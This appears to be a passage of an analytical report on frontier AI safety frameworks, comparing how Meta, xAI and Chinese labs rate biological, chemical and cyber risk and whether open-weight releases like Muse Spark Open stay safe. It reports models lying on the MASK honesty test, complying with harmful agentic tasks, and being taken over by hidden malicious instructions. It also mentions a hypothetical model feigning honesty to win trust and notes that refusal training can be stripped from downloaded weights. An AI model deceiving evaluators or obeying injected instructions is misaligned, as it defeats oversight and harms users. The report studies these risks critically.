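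In June Meta released a version in which several copies of the model reason together for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* keeps the same ratings.

### Muse Spark 1.1 may be "high" in cyber too

By July Meta could no longer rely on the model's weakness in cybersecurity. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, gives the new version's score on the hacking puzzles as 93 per cent. The model still failed nearly all of the harder tests, but the main change from April was that Meta could not rule out that it was high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards.

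Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological weapons and applied it to two kinds of attacker. One is a small group with little or moderate skill that wants a known weapon of medium impact. The other is a skilled, well-funded group that wants a weapon as destructive as the worst known agents. Meta calls these outcomes CB-1 and CB-2, but they are not the same as Anthropic's thresholds with those names.

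Muse Spark 1.1 was also the first version that Meta opened to outside developers, through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on Meta's servers. Developers could write their own instructions and connect the model to tools. Meta adapted its safeguards to this and again rated the residual risk moderate or lower in every area. It treated the added risk from the API as an upper bound for all its products, because it reasoned that API customers could do more with the model than chatbot users could.

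That was a sensible bound for a model that Meta kept on its own servers. But someone who has downloaded the weights can do everything an API customer can, and can also retrain the model and run it without monitoring. Alongside the normal model, Meta tested a "helpful-only" variant that had never had refusal training. This variant is the closest thing in the report to a downloaded copy whose owner has removed the refusals. Meta used it to measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, not to assess the model's safety.

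### From "not suitable" to release

In May 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release. Under the April framework, he is one of the two executives who rate Meta's models and decide whether to release them.

In August, Meta released its first open-weight model in the series, Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters derived from Muse Spark. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated it moderate or lower for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but marked the last two ratings "inferred". That presumably means Meta reasoned from other evidence instead of running the full set of tests. The release still fits the framework easily, because a model rated moderate or lower needs no special safeguards.

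Meta's plans for its larger models were less clear. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes it as based on Muse Spark 1.2, with additional safety training for use outside Meta's controls. Three months earlier, Meta had rated the version before 1.2 high in biology and possibly high in cybersecurity.

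Meta describes the risks only briefly in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It says that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it gave the model extra safety training for that reason. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

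This is a third framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta was already using this name on 12 October, in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Meta doesn't explain in either announcement how the new framework differs from the April one.

"Met the thresholds" also describes the final decision. A model would meet them whether Meta rated it moderate from the start or rated it high and considered its safeguards sufficient. The announcement doesn't specify which applied to Muse Spark Open. Under the April framework, Meta would have presumed that a minor modification of Muse Spark 1.1 was still high risk in biology.

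### Which safeguards survive the release?

Two of the three kinds of safeguard that Meta relied on in April and July, detecting persistent attackers and following users' behaviour over months, work only when requests pass through its own servers. When someone runs a downloaded copy, Meta sees no requests and has no account to close. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a cloud provider either. Several companies host the model and can add filters and monitoring, but an attacker has no reason to use a monitored service when the weights are free to download.

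A downloaded copy of a model keeps its refusal training, which will stop people who simply ask it for help with a weapon. But the owner of the copy can train the refusals out. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, written in 2024 about the Llama models, cites a study in which removing Llama 2's safety training cost 200 dollars. In 2025, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counted thousands of models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their guardrails. Hundreds of them were versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI had released that summer after delaying it for extra safety tests.

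None of this evidence is about Muse Spark Open, whose extra training may be harder to undo. Its size should also make retraining more expensive than it was for Llama 2. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, and on "unlearning" techniques that remove dangerous knowledge instead of training the model to withhold it. But Özcan and colleagues note that critics have found these methods either too damaging to a model's useful abilities or too easy to get round. Meta's phrase "strong safeguards" is too vague to count as a claim to have solved this problem.

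Doing what an attacker would do is a much better test than measuring a refusal rate. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Meta's April framework required a similar exercise for open releases, but Meta does not mention any result from it in the announcement of Muse Spark Open.

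The timing of the full report matters more for Muse Spark Open than it would for a closed model. If outside experts read a late report on a closed model and find a serious mistake, the developer can still tighten its filters or withdraw the service. Meta cannot do either for copies of Muse Spark Open that people downloaded before the report came out.

### How could a "high" model become safe to publish?

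Meta might have a good answer, and there are several that it could give.

Meta could have made the model less capable in the dangerous areas, for example by unlearning. Even a retrained copy would then give an attacker little help, and the release would have the same justification as Glimmer's. If Meta did this, the helpful-only version of Muse Spark Open should score clearly lower on the biology tests than Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta could show this in a single table.

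Better tests could also have shown that the model was below the threshold, as Google's later analysis did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This is more plausible for cybersecurity, where Meta was only unsure whether the model reached the threshold and the model was failing nearly all of the hard tests. It is less plausible for biology, where Meta had written that the model reached the threshold and repeated the finding in July.

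Meta may have changed its definitions when it renamed the framework. The same test results could get a lower rating if Meta raised the threshold for "high" or used a baseline that includes other companies' models. Meta would have some evidence for such a comparison, because in April the best of three open-weight models it tested did about as well as Muse Spark on the bottleneck tests. But the April framework does not let this comparison lower the pre-safeguard rating, so Meta would have had to change that rule first.

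Or Meta may trust the additional safety training. Its announcement suggests this, since the training and the "strong safeguards" are the only reasons it gives for thinking the release safe. Of the four explanations, this would be the weakest justification for the release, because Meta would be applying an argument that worked for a service under its control to a model that anyone can modify, without showing that the safeguards withstand modification.

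Meta left three central questions unanswered in its release announcement: how it had rated the model before safeguards, what a hostile user could get the model to do after retraining it, and what had changed since Wang called Muse Spark unsuitable in May.

### Meta's reasons and its critics

Meta publicly defends the release mostly by pointing to the benefits of openness. In the announcement, it argues that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help safety research across the field. The April framework explains that outsiders can inspect an open model themselves, which should improve the evaluation of risks in general. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI.

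Competition with China is the other motive. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to remain centred in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this.

These are serious arguments, and the one about inspection is partly right in this case. Outside researchers can now retrain Muse Spark Open and measure what Meta has not reported in its announcement, but it is too late for a bad result to prevent the release. The other arguments explain why Meta wanted to publish a strong model but have no bearing on how dangerous this one is. The April framework required Meta to reduce the risk, so benefits of this kind could not offset a high rating.

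Critics of the release have focused on control. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* accepts that open models lower costs and help people who defend computer systems, but warns that powerful abilities become harder to monitor once a model circulates widely, and that nobody can recall the weights. Özcan and colleagues had argued more generally the year before that developers decide alone whether an open release is safe, without a shared standard or outside oversight, so the public can only take their word for it.

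That complaint closely fits the Meta case. Meta wrote the April framework, rated its models under it, replaced it within about six months, and then judged that Muse Spark Open satisfied the new one. Each decision may have been reasonable, but no outside body had to agree to it.

### Muse Wonder stays closed

Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far, and kept their weights private. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), citing the model card, reports that without safeguards, Meta again could not rule out the high risk level for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower in every area. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »* adds that Meta tested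 the stronger of the two models, and that the safeguards include dedicated safety training and classifiers that run outside the model. Meta promised to publish the full report later, as it did for Muse Spark Open.

Neither account mentions a high finding for cyberattacks, although Meta had been unable to rule one out for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. It would be odd for a more capable model to have the lower rating. A change in the threshold or better evidence could explain it, or both outlets may have left the finding out.

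Wang said Meta treated the two families differently because, for reasons of security and performance, it generally does not open its most advanced technology. The decision therefore depends partly on how a model compares with Meta's other models. Muse Spark was near the top in May and had a stronger successor, Muse Wonder, by mid-October. But the April framework measures danger by what an attacker could do with a model, and the arrival of Muse Wonder did not reduce the help Muse Spark can give an attacker.

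## What have xAI and Chinese developers said about the same dangers?

Elon Musk's company xAI published model cards for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 between August 2025 and August 2026, and did not declare a capability threshold reached in any of them. Yet all three models scored more than twice as high as the average human expert on a test of practical virology. For most of this period, xAI's frameworks limited what a model would answer but not what it was able to do. Chinese companies have said much less about these dangers, though a Chinese research institute has published findings that resemble Google's and Anthropic's.

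### The draft limits of February 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of February 2025 named six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill and gave an example limit for each. The table compares these limits with the scores xAI later published, in per cent.

| Test | Example limit | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory problems) | 15 | Expert virologists 22.1; best models 35.4 | 60 to 71 (text questions only) | 54 | 67.4 |
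| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology) | 65 | GPT-4 82.2 | 87 to 88 | 91 | 90.0 |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50 | Experts 79 | 76 | 79 | 79.6 (open-ended version) |
| BioLP-bench (finding the mistake in a protocol) | 20 | Experts 38.4 | 44 to 47 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 30 | Best model 35, with ten attempts | 43 | 53 | Not reported |
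| WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice questions on hacking) | 50 | GPT-4 55.3 | 79 | 91 | 90.1 |

All six limits are below the reference scores, and in four cases an existing model had already passed the limit. Such a limit would be useless as a warning of future danger. The limits make more sense if xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, because a model that refuses to answer also scores low. xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds", which fits this reading, but it did not say outright that the safeguards would be on during testing.

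The Grok scores in the table come from tests without safeguards, and all of them exceed the example limits in xAI's draft. This does not mean that xAI broke a promise, because the limits were only examples, the draft applied to future models, and xAI never put it into effect. But the draft was the closest xAI came to publishing a level of ability that would count as too high.

### A criterion that a model can meet by refusing

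xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) replaced the draft in August, six months later instead of the promised three. It kept most of the tests but dropped the limits on their scores, and set two criteria for releasing a model.

The first concerns biology and chemistry. xAI and SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions, and xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. The restricted topics include planning an attack, evading controls on the sale of materials, acquiring listed pathogens, and laboratory methods for altering or growing them. AI filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal when they detect one.

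The second concerns loss of human control over AI. A model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

A model can pass the first criterion either by not knowing the answers or by refusing to give them. A model that knows almost nothing about pathogens and one that knows more than any virologist would both pass if each answered 3 per cent of the restricted questions. If xAI then made the second model far more capable, it would pass again as long as its filters kept working. The framework sets no level of ability at which xAI would have to tell the public that something had changed, so readers can't expect a declaration under it however capable Grok becomes.

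xAI had a reasonable argument for working this way. It already had filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, so a capability threshold would not have led to any new filter. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman conceded in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that a capability threshold is unnecessary in biology and chemistry if a company bases its case on safeguards.

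But Anthropic and Google also tie the protection of model weights to capability thresholds, and a refusal rate does not measure what a thief could do with stolen weights. xAI said in August that its security would stop a motivated non-state attacker, but it did not tie stronger security to more capable models.

The 5 per cent limit is also lenient. If each restricted question had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, and someone who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it for every question. xAI did not say whether it would measure the rate with or without jailbreaks.

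In cybersecurity, xAI still cited its models' low capability to justify relying on training and instructing them to refuse clearly criminal requests. Outside testers had found the models weaker than a human professional at attacks that require many steps in sequence. xAI did not set a score at which these measures would no longer be enough.

### Grok 4 had "expert-level" biology

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August.

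In its model card, xAI calls Grok 4's expert-level biology the "area of highest concern" and writes that it significantly exceeds the human baselines. xAI also reports strong abilities in chemistry. Because of these results, it added narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons, and it judged that Grok 4 with its safeguards presents a low risk overall.

This has the same structure as "high before safeguards, moderate after", except that xAI has no name for the pre-safeguard finding. xAI also warns that a high score indicates a greater ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". That distinction between capability and residual risk is fair, but a developer with a capability threshold would still have to report the capability.

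An early version of the card came closer to a declaration. It said that tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon. The institute thought the same of other leading models. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed this passage on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the card's date. xAI may have had a harmless reason, such as a disagreement over what it was allowed to publish. But the brief passage contained the only sentence about non-experts, the attackers covered by OpenAI's High threshold in biology, and xAI kept its more reassuring claim that third-party tests had found Grok 4 weaker than a professional hacker.

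The card also omits the figure that matters most under xAI's own framework, the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that Grok 4 answered, so readers cannot check whether the model met the first criterion. The card does give the share of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered, which was close to zero even with jailbreaks, but these requests covered crime in general. Grok 4 did meet the second criterion, with a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent.

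### Stein-Perlman's objections

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was about loss of control. He thought MASK had almost nothing to do with that danger, because it tests whether a model lies when its instructions push it towards a particular answer. A model with harmful goals of its own could behave honestly throughout the test to win people's trust. He also thought a limit of one in two was far too high even for a relevant test. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent. A model can therefore be honest much less than half the time and still pass.

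He was just as sceptical about security. The week xAI published the framework, news reports said the company had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code base. Neither incident involved model weights, but the second casts doubt on xAI's claim, since a motivated attacker can bribe or hack an employee. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, without revealing sensitive details.

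He also tested the safeguards against misuse by asking Grok 4 directly how to make sarin, a nerve agent. About a week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied. A week later it refused, apparently because xAI had begun to filter certain words. One request is a very small test, and it doesn't show how Grok handled the other restricted topics. But it suggests that xAI's test questions were easier to recognise as harmful than real requests, perhaps because they stated the harmful purpose openly. xAI's case for safety in biology depended on the new safeguards, but it had not reported any attempt by skilled testers to break them.

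When Stein-Perlman republished the criticism about two weeks after the framework appeared, he wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement from anyone else. He thought misuse through a company's own service was a fairly small problem compared with theft of the model weights and loss of control, so his harshest judgements were not about biology. This matters when comparing his verdict with Anthropic's and OpenAI's declarations, most of which were about misuse.

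### From numbers to undefined tiers

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both criteria unchanged. xAI wrote it to comply with California's new law and took over the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The August framework had focused on more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. xAI had therefore lowered the scale of harm it was mainly concerned with, but the test a model had to pass stayed the same.

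In June 2026 xAI dropped the limit of one in 20 and the limit on dishonesty. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) relies only on the undefined "risk tiers" and a judgement of whether each risk is acceptable. This is an improvement in one respect, because a judgement can take capability into account and the old criterion could not. xAI now writes that evaluations, together with evidence such as attacks by human experts, help it decide whether "the threshold has been reached". But it does not publish the threshold, and it promises only to document the results of its assessments, not to publish them.

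The same framework contains xAI's strongest statement about cyberattacks, that leading models connected to tools can already give "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits, and planning and carrying out an attack. In December, xAI was still saying that its own models were weaker than a human professional. The new statement is about leading models in general and does not name Grok, so it isn't a declaration. But xAI calls Grok a frontier model, so a reader might expect it to explain whether the statement applies to Grok.

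### Grok 4.20 and the moving baseline

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April while the December framework was in force, says that xAI was releasing the model with "safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold". It does not say what this threshold was or whether the model had reached it.

Grok 4.20 did about as well as Grok 4 in biology and better in cybersecurity. xAI thought the human scores it used for comparison probably underestimated experts working on problems they knew well, so a model that beats those scores may not beat such experts. xAI also wrote that Grok 4.20 was worse than people at planning genetic cloning, although its table gives the model 67 per cent and people 60.

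It concluded that, with safeguards, the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. On cyberattacks, it argued that Grok 4.20 did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not substantially increase the risk.

Both arguments are about marginal risk. The second compares Grok with other companies' models, a comparison that is not part of Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's or Meta's thresholds. Under xAI's reasoning, a model could be as dangerous as the most dangerous one on the market and still get a reassuring result. The comparison with earlier Groks has a similar weakness, because if each model is only slightly riskier than the last, xAI can truthfully make the same claim every time while the total risk grows. OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from small improvements when it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

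Some of the safeguards that this conclusion relied on also appear weaker than before. On AgentHarm, a test in which a user asks a model to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 complied in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4. On another test, malicious instructions hidden in the material the model was working with took control of it in 33 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. xAI said it would explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring. Neither test is about biological weapons. xAI reported that its filter stopped almost all direct requests about those, but gave no figure.

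### Grok 4.6 is "below" thresholds that xAI has not published

By August 2026 the company also traded as SpaceXAI. Of the three cards, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) makes the clearest statement about a threshold, reporting that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. FAIF is the June framework, which the card says defines these thresholds. The framework contains no number, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the thresholds the model scored or what score would have been too high.

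The finding is surprising given the scores. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 got 67.4 per cent on the virology test, three times the expert average. In August 2025 xAI treated similar scores for Grok 4 as its area of highest concern. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Grok 4 answered only the text questions, and xAI later reported a lower score, 55 per cent, for the same model. But these results do not suggest that Grok became worse at virology, so the different conclusion must come mostly from how xAI interprets them.

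The new interpretation could be reasonable. Nearly every leading model now beats the experts on written biology tests, so a company might well decide that a high score proves little about real attacks. It would then need other evidence that the model gives little help, such as a trial with people. The card's biology chapter describes no such trial, only question sets and refusal rates.

SpaceXAI also limits its conclusion to trained attackers, saying the scores indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Someone with training has less to gain from an AI model, at least on tasks they already know how to do. OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 concern people with less training, so Grok 4.6 could give a trained biologist little help and still exceed either threshold.

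SpaceXAI reports that its new model's cybersecurity gains are mainly in defensive work, and its figures support this. Compared with Grok 4.5, the model improved by about nine points at fixing security flaws in code, about five at exploiting known flaws in web applications, and less than one at reproducing crashes and building exploits for known flaws in software. Outside testers, whom the card does not name, received a version without restrictions and, according to the company, confirmed its results.

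Grok 4.6's safeguards did well in SpaceXAI's own tests. The model refused every dangerous request in two sets of biology and chemistry questions, and complied with 0.04 per cent of attempts in a standard collection of jailbreaks. It did worse on another public set, complying with 3.9 per cent, up from 1.5. SpaceXAI has written that it takes the harm of refusing useful biology work as seriously as the risk of aiding malicious use.

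xAI has thus reversed the shift from low capability to safeguards that its American rivals had made. In 2025 Stein-Perlman counted it, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, among the companies that relied on safeguards in biology. A year later it was back to reporting low capability, though it kept the safeguards.

### Chinese companies

The twelve frameworks that METR counted include one from Naver in South Korea and one from G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from a Chinese company. At least one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models), had promised to write one when it and fifteen other companies signed the commitments in Seoul in 2024.

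The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai and Xiaomi (MiMo) are competitors, and each decides for itself what to test and publish. A company without a framework has not said in advance which abilities it would consider too dangerous, but it may still run tests and report results when it releases a particular model. The list is therefore not evidence about any single release.

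In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If that is right, outsiders know as little about DeepSeek's findings as they did about Meta's for Llama 4.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised, among other things, to assign staff to safety, to test models by attacking them and to be more open about their work. A company can keep all of these promises without setting a capability threshold that it might later have to declare reached.

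### The Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-supported research institute, has gone much further than these companies. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and then a technical report applying the framework to recent Chinese and American models.

The framework has two lines for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the lab considers intolerable. These lines divide models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control the release. In the red zone, it should suspend development or release. The yellow line has a similar purpose to Google's alert threshold, but crossing it should lead to stronger safeguards, while reaching Google's threshold need not.

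The lab found no model in the red zone. Its results for the main dangers were as follows:

| Danger | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Automated AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
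| Biological and chemical weapons | Cannot rule out that most models are yellow |

The last result is worded the same way as Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, and for a similar reason. The lab said it would need more detailed threat modelling and deeper tests before it could claim anything stronger. Its finding is still weaker than Anthropic's because the yellow line is only a warning level.

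The report shows that Chinese researchers take these dangers seriously and can test for them, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything. Anthropic's own policy requires it to act on such a finding, whereas a developer can ignore what the Shanghai AI Lab writes about its model. A developer that has already made the weights public could do little in response anyway.

### Rules with other priorities

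Domestic regulation probably explains part of the companies' silence. China regulated generative AI earlier than most countries, with rules for public services that took effect in August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules focus on illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, personal data and intellectual property. A company preparing a release therefore has strong reasons to test its model on these subjects, and much less reason to test whether it could help someone grow a pathogen.

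A Chinese national standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of human control. The framework is guidance, unlike the rules on content, which are binding.

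## Were the undeclared models as capable as the declared ones?

Some models that their developers had not declared dangerous scored nearly as well on biology tests in 2026 as models that had been declared dangerous. The gaps were larger in cybersecurity. A high score on a biology test is weak evidence that a model can help anyone make a weapon, so some of the declarations may have been too cautious.

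When a developer publishes no finding, its model may simply be weaker than the declared ones. The developer may also use a higher or differently worded threshold, or it may not have run the tests or not have published them. Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is weaker | One tester runs the same tests on both models, gets round their refusals, and finds a clear gap |
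| The threshold differs | The scores are close, but the developers use different definitions, cut-offs or burdens of proof |
| The developer did not test, or did not publish | The scores are close, and the developer has published neither results nor reasons |

Outsiders with access to a model can test whether it is weak. They can rarely find out whether a developer skipped a test or kept the result private, because the developer publishes nothing in either case. Someone would have to inspect the developer's records to tell.

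### Similar scores, different findings

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* allows a fairly direct comparison, because Meta ran the same biology tests on its own model and its rivals' models. The table shows scores on four of the tests, in per cent, alongside each developer's finding. Experts average 22.1 per cent on the virology test.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Molecular biology | Work with human pathogens | ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | Developer's finding in biology |
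|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 49.7 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 87.3 | High before safeguards |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 77.5 | High |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 89.9 | Below the alert threshold |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.6 | 45.1 | 53.8 | 79.5 | Developer has no published framework |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.1 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 64.7 | No risk level given |

The scores do not show that Google's model was weaker, so they do not explain why Google's finding differs from Meta's and OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 2.6 points behind GPT-5.4 in virology. When Meta retested Gemini 3.1 Pro for its July report, the model scored 44.6, which was 2.3 points lower than in April. On a test of about 350 questions, the size of OpenAI's virology set, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest score on five of the ten biology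 and chemistry tests in Meta's April summary table, and tied for the highest on a sixth.

Meta removed refused questions before it calculated the scores in this comparison, so a model that refused the most dangerous questions was marked only on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 refused so many questions that Meta left it out of the biology results. The table therefore can't show how these models compare with those of Anthropic, the company that made the first declaration.

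The findings differ mainly because the companies set different conditions. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and treated it as High, as it had GPT-5.2, although its own test results were mixed. GPT-5.4 beat the virologists but scored below the experts' consensus of 54 per cent on open-ended questions about faulty protocols. On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat the experts' consensus only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. OpenAI did not claim that these results proved the model dangerous.

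Google requires more before it declares a threshold reached. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model can give "highly accurate and actionable information" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that its instructions for critical stages are not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. Three months earlier, Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as only "occasionally actionable". The newer description is more worrying, but Google did not declare the threshold reached for either model, and it kept its safeguards on for both. Google also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on each problem, so a weak test setup probably doesn't explain why it found the model below the threshold.

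Meta's condition is easier to meet. Meta wrote 44 tasks about the "bottlenecks" that would stop a real attacker, and counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned half the points on an expert's marking scheme. The schemes also listed critical failures, but Meta left these out of the results because its experts disagreed about what counted as one. An answer could therefore pass despite a mistake that would ruin the attack. Google's experts, who were looking for complete instructions, might have rejected the same answer.

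The best explanation for why Google did not declare the threshold reached for Gemini 3.1 Pro is thus that its threshold is different, though this does not show whether Google's threshold is too high or the others' are too low. The companies could make progress on that question by running each other's tests. Meta could not run its bottleneck tasks on closed models because that would have meant sending dangerous material to a competitor's servers. If Meta shared the tasks, Google could run them on Gemini.

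Weakness is a much better explanation for why Llama 4 Maverick was undeclared. Its virology score of 26.1 is only slightly above the experts' average, and xAI's draft framework had listed a best model score of 35.4 two months before Meta released Llama 4. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta's framework did not commit the company to publishing an assessment of Llama 4, and warned that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Llama 4's biology capabilities were probably too weak for it to be such a model.

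### In cybersecurity the gap was real

In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High. In this case the scores support the different findings. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Muse Spark scored 43.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks across several machines, Muse Spark completed 0 of 10, while GPT-5.4 completed 5 of 11 in an earlier version.

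By July this explanation fits less well. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59 per cent on CyberGym, well behind GPT-5.5's 81.8. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, it solved five of 869 tasks within two hours, against 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta placed its model "in the mid-field" on finding flaws, but wrote that it could not rule out high risk. That conclusion is about as strong as OpenAI's for GPT-5.4, although Muse Spark 1.1 completed almost none of the long attacks.

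Opening the model to outside developers gave Meta another reason to be cautious. But readers who used the two declarations to compare the models would have thought them much closer in ability than they were.

### Open-weight models in Meta's biology tests

Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, scored eight points below Muse Spark in virology. On ProtocolQA, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which OpenAI treated as High. Moonshot AI had no published threshold to report such results against. The model also had weak defences, refusing 21 per cent of the dangerous requests in the BioTIER test, while Meta's chatbot refused 98 per cent.

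Meta's most informative comparison was with three open-weight models that it did not name. It could give them the bottleneck tasks because it could run them on its own isolated computers. The best of them reached the "possibly enabling" mark on nine of 16 biological tasks, compared with eight for Muse Spark, and on eight of 15 chemical tasks, compared with ten for Muse Spark. Both models reached it on 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning and avoiding detection.

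By Meta's own standard, then, this model would probably be high risk before safeguards, and anyone could download it. Meta used the same open-weight model to mark all the answers, though, and a model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. The tests also had few tasks. But Meta gave the models no search or other tools, so the results could just as well underestimate what an attacker could get from the models.

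Without the model's name, outsiders can't check whether its developer had published a finding. If the developer had published nothing, the model's lack of capability would be a poor explanation, at least under Meta's threshold.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has tested several Chinese models, which provides a useful check on developers' claims about themselves. In an early evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

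In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the evaluation covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. CAISI combined the results from these five subjects into a single score, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, for example raising a 50% chance to about 75%. V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, the previous leader among Chinese models.

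DeepSeek's own estimate was more favorable, putting V4 Pro three to six months behind the leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The company compared the model's reasoning and its work as an agent with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology, while Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro was below even its alert threshold. If V4 Pro matched both models in biology too, whether DeepSeek should have declared it would depend on whether one applied OpenAI's threshold or Google's.

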